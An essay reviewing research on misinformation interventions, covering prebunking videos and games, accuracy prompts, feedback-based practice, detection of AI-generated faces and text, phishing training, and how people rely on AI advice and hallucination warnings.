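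A first study, with 974 people and no video, checked that the site behaved like a real platform. Negative posts held people's attention longer and got more shares, and positive ones got more likes. The four experiments with the video differed mainly in what the feed contained.

| Study | People | Posts in the feed | Effect of the video on sharing emotional posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 953 | 120 real tweets | None found |
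| 3 | 962 | 80 real tweets | None found |
| 4 | 951 | 80 invented posts, some using one of five manipulation techniques | None found |
| 5 | 966 | 54 invented posts, with emotional language as the only technique | Less sharing, d = 0.16 |

The video had no reliable effect on likes or viewing time in any study. A few differences appeared, but they vanished or changed direction when the researchers left out inattentive participants.

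The results with real tweets are hard to interpret because emotional language is not always manipulative. A delighted tweet about a new baby is emotional, but the video gives people no reason not to share it. Study 4 is a better test because its posts included the same kind of clear manipulation as Study 5. The researchers calculated that its data were about 50 times as likely if the video had no effect on sharing as if it had one. Scrolling alone doesn't seem to stop the video from working, since the effect in Study 5 was close to the 0.21 that the original laboratory experiments found for sharing. Wang and colleagues conclude that people struggle to apply the lesson when other kinds of content compete for their attention. That is plausible, but they compared feeds across separate studies and did not randomly assign people to them.

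Sharing is also an indirect sign of noticing, since someone may spot the emotional language and share the post anyway because it is funny or they agree with it. Still, the conditions favoured the video, because participants had to let it play to the end and saw the test posts immediately afterwards. On a real platform, they could have scrolled past the video.

### Judging whether the claim is true

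Even if Dan notices that a post plays on fear, he still doesn't know whether it is true. The headline "Terrified families flee as wildfire destroys town" is emotional but may be accurate, and the onion headline that fooled Ben was false despite its calm tone.

Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues (2024), in *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*, tested whether recognising manipulation helps people judge truth. In five studies with 7,286 people, they used headlines based on real examples of true and false news, and varied whether these contained emotional manipulation. The inoculation video on emotional manipulation helped people recognise the technique, as in earlier work, but did not help them tell true headlines from false ones.

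Suppose the video lowers belief in every emotional headline by 10 percentage points, and half of the true and half of the false headlines are emotional. Average belief then falls by 5 points for both true and false headlines, so the gap between them stays the same. Van der Linden and colleagues cite several studies in which misinformation contained more negative emotion than other content, so a test with equally emotional true and false headlines may underestimate the video's value in an ordinary feed.

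Pennycook and colleagues found that the video improved truth judgements only when combined with an accuracy prompt, a message that draws people's attention to whether content is accurate. The prompt alone had not improved them either. The improvement came from greater belief in true headlines, whereas critics found that prebunking games made people more suspicious in general.

Pennycook explained the reasoning behind the prompt in a podcast interview, *Gordon Pennycook on how to improve a prebunking technique*. People deciding what to share often ask whether a post is important or will make them look good, and give little thought to whether it's true. Similarly, a viewer who has just learned about manipulation may look only for tricks. The prompt may get them to also ask whether the underlying claim is true, and to accept it if it is. The result fits this explanation but doesn't establish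 it.

Other kinds of short lessons can help too. *Combating misinformation* compared nine interventions with 33,233 Americans and found that a wide variety of them improved discernment between true headlines and false or misleading ones, both in judging accuracy and in deciding what to share.

### Sharing on real platforms

Most of what researchers know about sharing comes from asking people what they would share, and studies of what people actually post are much rarer. Lu and colleagues' meta-analysis found, across eight estimates of intended sharing, that inoculation improved people's preference for sharing true over false content by 0.18 standard deviations. Other researchers have criticised the meta-analysis's methods.

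In *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) ran two preregistered studies on Twitter, now X, aiming advertisements at followers of accounts that had posted misinformation. One group was meant to receive a 30-second video about emotional manipulation, and the other a video about how children learn. In the first study, with 100,000 accounts in each group, 0.47% of tweets with links led to unreliable sites in both groups. In the second, with about 324,000 accounts in each group, the researchers found no reduction in angry, fearful or sad posts and retweets.

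These results provide little evidence about the video's effect because so few people in the treatment group saw it. To protect privacy, Twitter showed the advertisements to only about 30% of the users on the researchers' list and filled the rest of the audience with people it considered a match. Only about a quarter of the targeted users watched, so at most 7.5% of the treatment group saw the video, and the researchers could not tell which users those were. If the video had cut these viewers' links to unreliable sites by 10%, the rate for the whole group would have fallen only from 0.47% to about 0.4665%, a change too small to distinguish from ordinary differences between users.

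The noisy data contained some significant differences, but the video seemed to increase an emotion, reduce it or have no effect on it depending on whether the researchers compared the hours or the days around the launch. Anyone who chose the period after seeing the data could have reported that the video worked.

Roozenbeek and colleagues also give reasons to expect even a video that works to have a small effect on sharing. It can change the behaviour only of people who share misleading posts by mistake, rather than from political loyalty or habit. These people must watch the video, learn from it, and then, before the lesson fades, come across a misleading post they would otherwise have shared. The paper mentions one experiment with a larger effect, in which Lees and colleagues gave participants a quiz on spotting internet trolls. Participants retweeted less of everything for a week afterwards,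 which looks more like Carla's blanket caution than Ana's discernment.

The Instagram study did find a difference in behaviour. The treatment group clicked a link below the poll to learn more about prebunking in 0.31% of the poll's appearances, compared with 0.11% for the control group. But the treatment group again consisted of people who had chosen to watch the video, and a click shows curiosity about prebunking rather than a reduction in sharing misinformation.

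### How long the effects last

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments that followed 11,759 Americans for about a month. One experiment used a text about climate science, one used the Bad News game and three used the emotional-language video. Some participants received a second lesson, called a booster, eight or nine days after the first. The table gives the difference from the control group in standard deviations. The video figures come from the last experiment.

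| Lesson | Immediately | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video | 0.30 | Not measured | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The rows measure different outcomes. In the text experiment, participants read a misleading petition and then estimated what percentage of climate scientists accept that humans are causing climate change (the correct answer is 97%). The petition lowered the average estimate from 84% to 80% among people who had no lesson, but the estimate rose from 85% to 92% among those who had just read the prebunking text. That text included both a warning and a message about the scientific consensus, so readers could do well a month later by remembering one fact. The result doesn't show that they could resist a different piece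 of misinformation.

Players of Bad News rated how reliable misleading posts were, and their advantage had shrunk by two thirds after nine days. Some of it may have remained, but the experiment had only about 135 people per group instead of the planned 220, and the 95% interval at nine days ran from almost exactly zero to 0.50. That interval overlaps heavily with the one for the text, so the evidence that the effect of games fades faster is suggestive at best. Because the ratings covered only misleading posts, we can't tell whether players had become worse at distinguishing misleading posts from reliable ones or less suspicious of posts in general.

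The video's effect lasted a month in participants who had rated posts straight after watching, and such a test by itself helps a lesson last. In the first study by Capewell and colleagues, people tested immediately after a video were still better than a control group 48 hours later at telling untrustworthy posts from neutral ones, by 0.42 standard deviations. For people first tested at 48 hours, the difference was 0.01. A game gave very similar results. Maertens and colleagues list testing among the things that work as boosters, and say in their discussion that without a booster the effects of the game and the video lost significance within two weeks. Someone who watches a prebunking advertisement and takes no test may therefore retain little of the benefit four days later.

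The APA statement summarises the evidence more favourably, reporting that effects last at least a week, and three months or more with brief reminders. A reviewer of the Maertens paper objected to calling even a month "long-term", since vaccines can protect people for decades. According to the paper's *Peer Review File*, the researchers replied that memory research uses the term for anything longer than a few seconds. They also predicted that more than five boosters would make the effects last for many months, but did not test this. In the published paper, they accept that psychological inoculation generally protects people less than a vaccine does and wears off sooner.

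### Memory and boosters

Maertens and colleagues compared McGuire's explanation, that threat motivates people to resist, with the simpler possibility that protection lasts as long as people remember the lesson. They quizzed participants on the lesson and asked how motivated they felt to resist misinformation. Across the experiments, memory predicted resistance better than motivation did. This correlation alone doesn't show that memory causes resistance, because attentive people may both remember more and judge posts better.

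The boosters provide a stronger test because the researchers assigned them at random. In the last video experiment, some people rewatched the original video, some watched a reminder of how emotional language works, and some watched a warning about the threat of misinformation without a reminder of the technique.

| Second video | Effect on telling manipulative from neutral posts after 29 days | Improvement in memory from the second video |
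|---|---|---|
| Unrelated video | 0.23 | (comparison group) |
| Threat warning | 0.26 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Original video again | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Reminder of the technique | 0.44 | 0.27 |

The threat warning had almost no effect, even on motivation, which is evidence against the idea that fear makes prebunking work. The reminder worked best, as expected under the memory account. But watching the original video again improved memory at least as much as the reminder did, and it left people hardly better at judging posts than those who got no booster. So remembering the lesson's content may not be enough. The reminder may have helped people remember how to use it, though the intervals around these estimates are wide enough that chance could explain some of the pattern.

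The other experiments had similar results. Playing a short second version of Bad News clearly improved memory of the game but had no significant effect on ratings of misleading posts a month after the first game. The climate text had an effect of 0.28 among people who read it once and 0.48 among those who reread it, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Maertens and colleagues write that boosters consistently helped to restore the effects. Their data support that claim more firmly for memory than for resistance to misinformation.

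### Whether small effects add up

Defenders of prebunking reply that small effects matter when a campaign is cheap and reaches millions of people. Van der Linden and colleagues paid $8.25 for each thousand times their advertisement appeared. At their rates, reaching a million people would cost about $20,000, and about 121,000 of them would watch at least half the video. If the video caused the whole gap of 21 percentage points, about 26,000 more people would be able to name fearmongering in a poll, at less than a dollar each. That is a good price for teaching people to recognize fearmongering when asked, but most of them may never use the skill unprompted.

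The largest experiment on behaviour tested accuracy prompts without a full prebunking lesson. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin, Pennycook and colleagues, 2024) reports results from 33 million Facebook users. Some saw advertisements reminding them to think about accuracy, including a nine-second video that mentioned emotional language. In the hour after the first advertisement, the number of people who shared any misinformation fell by 1.8%, without a significant drop in other posts.

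Few people share misinformation in any given hour, so the 1.8% effect amounts to about 38 people per million (95% interval 7 to 69). At the Instagram price, showing the advertisement a million times would cost $8,250, or roughly $220 for each person who refrained from sharing misinformation for an hour. Among users who had shared misinformation in the previous week, the effect was 570 people per million, which lowers the cost to about $14 per person. The researchers detected no effect over the full three weeks, during which users saw about three of the advertisements.

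More frequent reminders may work better. In a second experiment, on Twitter, users saw about three a day for more than a week. Among active users who had previously shared misinformation, the chance of sharing low-quality content fell by 3.7% to 6.3%. One person's decision not to share a post may also keep hundreds of others from seeing it, so the $14 could be worth spending.

Reaching more people also multiplies a campaign's side effects. Suppose a campaign makes a million viewers 2 percentage points less likely to believe a false story and 0.2 points less likely to believe a true one. If each viewer reads the earlier stream of 1,000 stories, 50 of them false, the campaign prevents a million false beliefs and nearly two million true ones.

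## Practice on real and fake examples with feedback

In practice with feedback, learners see a mixture of true and false items, judge each one, and find out immediately whether they were right. This gives them a chance to learn what sets false stories apart from true ones, which they would not get from seeing only false stories.

Suppose Carla practises on equal numbers of true and false health headlines. Unnamed experts appear in 70% of the false ones and 20% of the true ones, and a photograph accompanies 90% of both. With feedback, she can learn that a headline citing unnamed experts is false 78% of the time (70 out of every 90), while one with a photograph is as likely to be true as false. If she saw only false headlines, photographs would look like the better warning sign. If she saw both kinds but never got the answers, she could not connect unnamed experts with falsehood. If unnamed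 experts were equally common in both kinds, she could learn the answers to these headlines from feedback, but nothing that would help her judge new ones.

Feedback can also correct people who misread a clue. In research on AI-generated faces described on a University of Southampton project page, people took very well-proportioned faces to be human, although such faces were more likely to be artificial. Practice without feedback would not reveal this mistake. In *AI Hyperrealism* (2023), Miller and colleagues found that the people who made the most errors about AI-generated faces were also the most confident.

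### Wrong answers in the classroom

Multiple-choice tests expose students to false statements. Roediger and Marsh (2005), in *The Positive and Negative Consequences of Multiple-Choice Testing*, examined what students later remember of the wrong options. Students answered multiple-choice questions without learning the correct answers, then took a second test that required them to write the answers themselves. The researchers warned them not to guess.

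Taking the first test helped students recall correct answers, but they also wrote down some of its wrong options as facts. They did this more often when the original questions had offered more wrong options. Without feedback, a student who picks "Sydney" as the capital of Australia may give the same answer again later.

In *Feedback Enhances the Positive Effects and Reduces the Negative Effects of Multiple-Choice Testing*, Butler and Roediger (2008) had students read passages and take a multiple-choice test. Students received feedback with the correct answers immediately, after a delay or not at all. On a later written test, both immediate and delayed feedback increased the number of correct answers and reduced the number of wrong options that students repeated. All groups had the same exposure to false options, so the difference came from the feedback.

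These experiments tested students on the same facts twice. Research on worked examples comes closer to teaching a skill, because students study a solution to one problem and then solve others. In *Finding and Fixing Errors in Worked Examples*, Große and Renkl (2007) gave learners probability problems with either correct solutions or a mix of correct and incorrect ones. Learners who already knew a good deal could benefit from the incorrect solutions, but beginners needed someone to point out the error. In *Case-Based Learning with Worked Examples in Complex Domains*, Stark, Kopp and Fischer (2011) also found that studying faulty diagnoses helped medical students when the feedback explained the fault, but not when it only gave the right answer.

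### Feedback after Bad News

The game Bad News gives players little practice with true news. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024) added a short practice round at the end. In two laboratory experiments, everyone played the game and then rated 12 posts, nine false and three true. Some people learned after each rating whether they had been right. A week later, everyone rated 12 different posts, which they had also rated before the game.

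The second experiment, with just over 300 people in the United Kingdom, compared three kinds of feedback. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much more each group's ratings changed than the ratings of people who played without feedback.

| Feedback after each rating | False posts | True posts |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | −0.35 | +0.47 |
| Right or wrong, with a question about the technique used | −0.21 (not significant) | +0.41 |
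| Right or wrong, with the most extreme rating shown as correct | −0.71 | +0.74 |

Ratings of true posts rose in all three groups, so the feedback did not work by making people more suspicious. The bottom row is the hardest to interpret, though it looks the most impressive. That group learned that the correct rating was always 1 or 7, and extreme ratings widen the gap even if people are no better at telling true posts from false ones. The simple feedback in the top row is better evidence because it counted any rating on the correct side of the midpoint as right. Asking about the technique seems to have reduced the benefit. Leder and colleagues suggest that people may have concentrated on guessing the technique and paid less attention to whether the post was reliable.

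They then added feedback to the public versions of Bad News and a similar game, Harmony Square. One practice headline read "Chipping imminent? Microchip company sets up office in 'Big Pharma's hometown.'" Players who called it misleading were told that they were right and that the headline hinted at a conspiracy without evidence. Those who called a true headline misleading were warned against being too sceptical.

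In the largest of these experiments, 2,558 people played Bad News, and 1,890 of them gave usable ratings before and after the game. The table shows the changes, with ratings on a seven-point scale. The last two rows come from the signal detection analysis, as Seabrooke and colleagues report it.

| Change from before to after the game | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of false posts | −0.26 | −0.37 |
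| Average rating of true posts | +0.20 | −0.27 |
| True minus false ratings (d) | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Discrimination, from the ROC curve (d) | 0.06 | −0.05 (not significant) |
| Suspicion (d) | 0.16 | 0.35 |

Without feedback, players grew more suspicious but no better at telling true from false. With feedback, discrimination rose by only 0.06, about a fifth of the gain in the difference score. Here too, players may just have started giving more extreme ratings. The test also had only two true posts and six false ones, so anyone who ranked both true posts above all the false ones before playing already had a perfect score and could not improve.

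The gain was larger in some of the other experiments. With feedback, discrimination rose by 0.39 among Harmony Square players and by 0.19 among Bad News players who rated the same posts. When Bad News players with feedback rated a standard set of eight headlines, the gain was again 0.06, but this time it was not significant. Seabrooke and colleagues call the improvement from feedback negligible, which is a fair description of the two 0.06 gains but not of the larger ones.

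The experiments in the public games did not assign players at random. The researchers switched feedback on for some weeks and off for others, so different kinds of people may have played in each period. The laboratory experiments used random assignment, but Leder and colleagues report the ROC analysis only for the public games. Together, the experiments give good evidence that feedback counteracts the suspicion these games cause, and weaker evidence that it improves discrimination.

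### Practice with headlines alone

Those experiments can't show what feedback does by itself because everyone in them also played a game. Modirrousta-Galian, Seabrooke and colleagues (2026), in *An Inductive Learning Intervention to Improve News Veracity Discernment*, removed the game. Inductive learning means working out a category from examples rather than from a definition. They chose this approach partly because people seldom judge news by rules. In an earlier study by the same group, participants said only 6% of the time that they had used a rule they could describe.

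Participants first looked at 32 headlines labelled true or false, in runs of eight true or eight false. They then classified 32 new headlines in mixed order, with feedback after each. Learners tend to compare each example with the one before it, so a run of false headlines draws attention to what false headlines share, while a mixed order draws attention to how they differ from true ones. Finally, participants rated about 30 headlines they had not practised on, without feedback. A control group did only this final rating. In the second experiment, the control group played Pac-Man for 15 minutes first.

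| People | Area under the ROC curve, control and trained | Bias towards "false", control and trained |
|---|---|---|
| 214 | 0.70, 0.75 | 0.06, 0.19 |
| 483 | 0.73, 0.76 (not significant) | 0.12, 0.18 |
| 438 | 0.74, 0.78 | 0.08, 0.26 |

Pooling the three experiments, discrimination improved by 0.24 standard deviations (95% interval 0.12 to 0.35) and suspicion rose by 0.43 (0.14 to 0.72).

Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues argue that this suspicion differs from the kind that prebunking games produce. If people rate false headlines as less true and their ratings of true ones stay the same, discrimination improves, but the bias score also rises because the average rating falls. The first two experiments fit this account well, since ratings of true headlines barely changed. In the third, which had the largest gain in discrimination, ratings of false headlines fell by 0.44 points on a six-point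 scale, and ratings of true ones fell by a smaller but significant 0.15 points. Practice with feedback can therefore still reduce belief in true news somewhat.

The researchers also ran the training without labels or feedback. Participants got no better at telling true headlines from false ones, and they rated both lower afterwards. This would be expected if people learn from the labels and feedback, while exposure alone makes them more doubtful. The comparison is loose, though, because this study had no control group and took place at a different time from the others.

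A month after the second experiment, the training no longer improved participants' judgements of headlines, and it did not help them tell real websites from fraudulent ones. An earlier study with fewer practice headlines, *Effects of inductive learning and gamification on news veracity discernment*, found no improvement even initially.

The main obstacle is probably that false headlines have few features in common. Recognising that vaccines do not contain microchips takes some knowledge of vaccines, which practice on election headlines does not teach.

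### AI-generated faces, text and video

Fake images offer more clues than fake headlines, because the program that makes them may leave visible traces. Seabrooke, Pattni and Higham (2025) used a similar kind of practice in *Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces*, with 661 people in four experiments. The artificial faces came from StyleGAN2, a program that generates realistic portraits. According to Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues, the largest improvement in telling real faces from artificial ones was 1.82 standard deviations, six times their own best result with headlines.

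Other trials have had much smaller effects. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) used a newer version of the program, StyleGAN3, and gave participants about five minutes of training. They saw six artificial faces with the flaws pointed out, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or hair that met the forehead oddly. They then classified ten faces with feedback and looked at the flaws again. The researchers tested typical adults and "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces. They recruited the trained and untrained groups separately.

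| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Typical adults: artificial faces called artificial | 31% | 51% |
| Typical adults: d′ | −0.49 | −0.07 |
| Typical adults: correct choices between a real and an artificial face | 42% | 48% |
| Super-recognisers: artificial faces called artificial | 41% | 64% |
| Super-recognisers: d′ | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| Super-recognisers: correct choices between a real and an artificial face | 54% | 64% |

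A negative d′ means that people did worse than guessing, because the artificial faces looked more real to them than the photographs did. Training brought typical adults up to chance but no higher. Their average d′ and c imply that they wrongly called about 46% of real faces artificial without training and about 51% with it. For super-recognisers, the same calculation gives about 37% in both cases, so with training they caught more fakes without mislabelling more real faces.

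Another trial, *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, randomly assigned 184 people to a short training session or to none. Afterwards, the trained group was 2.79 percentage points more accurate. It became better at identifying artificial faces but worse at identifying real ones.

Feedback also helps people detect AI-generated text. In *Humans Can Learn to Detect AI-Generated Texts, or at Least Learn When They Can't* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025), 254 Czech speakers saw pairs of texts, one by a person and one by the language model GPT-4o, and tried to tell which was which. Half the participants learned after each choice whether they had been right. Their accuracy improved, and their confidence came to match it better. Participants without feedback made the most mistakes when they felt most sure. Becoming more suspicious of all texts could not have raised anyone's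 score, because every pair contained exactly one text of each kind.

Wanting to do well does not seem to be enough to spot fake videos. Köbis, Doležalová and Soraperra (2021), in *Fooled Twice*, asked people to pick out deepfakes, videos in which AI has altered what a person appears to say or do. Neither a message about the harm deepfakes cause nor a payment for correct answers improved accuracy. Payment did improve people's judgements of news in the network meta-analysis of misinformation experiments. This may be because extra effort helps people recall what they already know about the news, while few people know what to look for in a deepfake.

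### How a cue expires

A flaw in generated images helps people spot fakes only while generators keep producing it. Suppose 40% of the faces from one program have a misplaced tooth, compared with 1% of real photographs, and a learner practises on equal numbers of each. A face with a misplaced tooth is then almost certainly fake. Normal teeth are weaker evidence that a face is real, since 62% of the faces with normal teeth are real. If a new version of the program produces the flaw in only 2% of its faces, that share falls to 50%, but someone relying on the earlier practice would still treat normal teeth as evidence that a face is real.

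The way these programs learn makes such changes likely. StyleGAN is a generative adversarial network, in which one part produces faces and another learns to distinguish them from photographs. Training adjusts the first part until the second can no longer do so, which tends to remove any flaw the second part can detect. Gray and colleagues point out that untrained super-recognisers did better than chance on StyleGAN2 faces in earlier research but not on the StyleGAN3 faces in their own. Many newer image generators use a different method, called diffusion, so they may not leave the same traces.

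Gray and colleagues trained and tested people on faces from the same program, so their results don't show whether the training would help with faces from another. They acknowledge that the training depends on visible flaws, and they cite work on morphed photographs, which blend two people's faces so that both can use one identity document. Training helped people spot these only when obvious flaws, such as blurred hair, remained. Skill may not carry over between media either. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* reports that spotting artificial faces and artificial voices is not a single ability.

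Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues think practice is easier to update than a list of warning signs. When a list goes out of date, researchers must find new signs before they can rewrite it. With practice, a trainer can replace the old examples and let learners find the new differences between real and fake for themselves. This works only while people can see those differences, and the trainer still has to know which examples are fake.

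### Deepfakes without an answer

Most people who come across a deepfake online get no feedback. In *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) studied the consequences with a video in which Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump. In the full version, the film-maker Jordan Peele reveals that he is providing the voice. They showed 2,005 people in the United Kingdom either the full video or a clip without the reveal, then asked whether Obama had really said it.

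The clips did not make people significantly more likely to believe that he had, but they left a little over a third unsure, compared with just over a quarter of those who saw the reveal. People who were unsure also reported less trust in news on social media. This is a correlation, since the researchers controlled which video people saw but not whether they felt unsure. People who already distrusted the news may have been less sure what to make of the clip.

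Warnings about deepfakes can have a similar effect. In two American experiments reported in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) told some participants about political deepfakes before showing them videos. The warning did not help them identify manipulated videos, but it made them more likely to think real ones were fake. A politician caught on camera could exploit this by claiming the recording is a deepfake.

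### Phishing tests at work

Many employers train staff to recognize phishing emails, which try to trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. The employer sends staff a harmless imitation, and anyone who clicks the link immediately sees a page explaining the mistake. This feedback comes during ordinary work, when people are not expecting a test.

*Phishing in Organizations* (2021) describes a 15-month experiment in which a training page did not help people avoid later phishing emails. The experiment involved more than 14,000 employees of one company, half of whom were shown the page if they clicked on a phishing email. A specialist company had designed the page according to published guidelines, but 801 employees in the training group clicked on two or more of the emails, compared with 647 in the group without training. One possible reason is that the page reassured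 people that somebody would catch their mistakes.

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) report a larger trial at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system in California. Over eight months, they sent ten simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees and randomly assigned them to different kinds of training or none. Trained employees failed the tests only about 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. Employees who had recently taken the compulsory annual computer security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

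The content of the email affected clicks far more than training did. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a request to update their Outlook password, while about 31% clicked on a supposed change to the holiday policy. For an email sent to 1,000 people, the difference is about 290 clicks, compared with the 17 that training would prevent. An attacker may need only one click, and even the least tempting email would get some.

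Part of the problem is that few employees studied the lesson. In the hospital trial, about three quarters spent a minute or less on the training page, and many closed it at once. Those who completed an interactive version were 19% less likely to fail later tests, but people who finish such a lesson are probably more careful already. Only employees who click get the explanation, and employees seldom learn from a simulation that a genuine email they distrusted was safe. Because simulations count only clicks on fake emails, a lower failure rate could also mean that staff had started to ignore messages in general.

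Lain and Jost (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, found that simulated phishing has some benefit, which comes from periodically reminding employees of the threat. Employees rarely read the training material, because they lacked time or did not expect it to be useful. Even for the employees who fell for phishing most often, the main problem was trouble paying attention rather than a lack of knowledge, so Lain and Jost conclude that making the training compulsory would not help. An employer could probably get much of the benefit from a regular one-line reminder.

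## Showing users the mistakes of AI systems

Employees can safely ignore every phishing email, but people who use an AI system have a harder task, because most of its answers are right and some are wrong. Companies and teachers warn users about the wrong answers and sometimes show them examples. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting an AI's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) distinguishes over-reliance, which is accepting incorrect advice, from under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice. A person who accepts everything from a very accurate system will do well on average but is still over-relying, because she would accept its errors too.

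Suppose Eva's AI assistant is right 90 times in 100. She accepts 95% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. A colleague then shows her a collection of its failures, and afterwards she accepts 75% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. For every 100 answers, she now catches 2 more errors but also rejects 18 more right answers. If accepting a right answer counts as a hit and accepting a wrong one as a false alarm, her d′ falls from 0.80 to 0.42, which means she has become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones as well as more suspicious. A study that counted only the errors she accepted would report an improvement, from 8 to 6.

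How much this harms Eva depends on what she does with the answers she rejects. If she looks them up, she spends extra time on the 18 that were right. If she relies on her own guesses instead, she will probably make more mistakes than before. Rejecting nine right answers for each error caught may still be worthwhile when an error could injure a patient.

### Algorithm aversion

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested how people react when they see a forecasting model make mistakes. In five studies, 2,367 participants predicted how well business students had done, or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. A statistical model predicted the same outcomes. In four of the studies, participants first saw the model's forecasts, a person's (usually their own), both or neither, with the correct answers to any forecasts they saw. They then chose whether their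 bonus would depend on the model's next forecasts or the person's.

The model was the better choice in every study, since the human forecasts had 15% to 29% more error for the students and 90% to 97% more for the airline passengers. Yet in all four studies, people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Most participants who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. Even those who saw it do better chose it less often than people who had not seen its forecasts, though in one study this difference was not significant.

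People were more forgiving of human errors than of the model's. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's forecasts. Seeing only their own forecasts lowered people's confidence in themselves from 2.70 to 2.47, but the drop was not significant.

It was reasonable for participants to lose some confidence in the model, since its forecasts of a student's percentile were off by about 23 places on average. Their mistake was to prefer a person whose forecasts were off by about 27. Participants had to choose one forecaster for all later forecasts, so they could not accept some of the model's forecasts and reject others. The studies show that seeing a model's errors makes people less willing to use it, but they don't measure whether people get better at telling its good forecasts from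 its bad ones.

Later research limited the finding. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people often prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's. This fits the 2015 results, in which people who had not yet seen the model make mistakes trusted it more than themselves.

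### Training with automation failures

Industrial plant operators faced a similar problem long before chatbots. An automated aid that raises alarms and diagnoses faults can lead them to make omission errors, where they miss a fault because the aid raised no alarm, and commission errors, where they follow a wrong recommendation.

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes an experiment in which 24 people trained on a simulated plant with a diagnostic aid. During training, some of them experienced faults that the aid missed, while the others were only told that failures might occur. Those who had experienced the misses later relied less on the alarms and made fewer omission errors. But they trusted the aid's diagnoses as much as the other group did and made as many commission errors.

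The training therefore helped only with the kind of failure that people had experienced. With 24 participants, the study could easily have missed a small effect on commission errors. Both kinds of error also come from trusting the aid too much, so counting them can't show whether the training made people waste time on correct alarms.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes, more pessimistically, that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training or instructions cannot prevent people from following faulty aids. The experiment by Bahner and colleagues suggests an exception, since its participants practised with a system that failed. People who practise with a system that nearly always works have little reason to check it.

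### Warnings about hallucinations

A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. Most chatbots display a general warning about them. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) tested such a warning on 419 Americans. Each participant read 18 answers to general questions, of which six were genuine, six contained a minor fabrication and six contained a major one. In one set, the researchers used the model GPT-3.5 to change "white" to "pale violet hue" for the minor version and to a brilliant neon green for the major one. For about half the participants, every answer carried a warning that it might contain inaccurate information. The table gives average accuracy ratings on a five-point scale.

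| Answer | Without warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Minor fabrication | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Major fabrication | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning lowered ratings of fabricated answers but not of genuine ones. Ratings of genuine answers had plenty of room to fall, so this is fairly good evidence that the warning did not cause general suspicion. The benefit was small, though. People called 25% of the minor fabrications inaccurate without the warning and 32% with it, and the warning did not reduce how often they liked or shared false answers. The task also asked them directly about accuracy, which people seldom consider when using a chatbot to get something done.

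Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured over-reliance and under-reliance on AI advice among 400 people, who answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT) and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. After each answer, participants saw advice from GPT-4o and could revise their response. About half the advice on the logic questions was wrong. Some people saw the advice alone. Others saw it with a reminder to verify it, with the model's least certain words highlighted, or without the final answer, which they had to work out themselves. The table covers the logic questions on which the participant and the model at first disagreed. The d′ values are calculated from the two percentages.

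| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |

The highlighting and the missing answer made people follow less advice of both kinds. The reminder significantly improved the researchers' overall measure of appropriate reliance (p = 0.04), but not for the jars. There, d′ was 0.56 without the reminder and 0.57 with it, if moving more than halfway towards the model's estimate counts as following it. Bo and colleagues compared the three methods with plain advice in four analyses, and the reminder's effect was the only significant improvement in 12 comparisons, so it could easily be due to chance.

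A more realistic trial found no effect from a warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students three cases that each fitted two diagnoses. After a student chose one, feedback labelled as ChatGPT's argued for the other. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it. Both groups were reluctant to follow the advice, so there was little reliance for the warning to reduce. Because both diagnoses were defensible, the trial could not show whether the advice students rejected was right or wrong.

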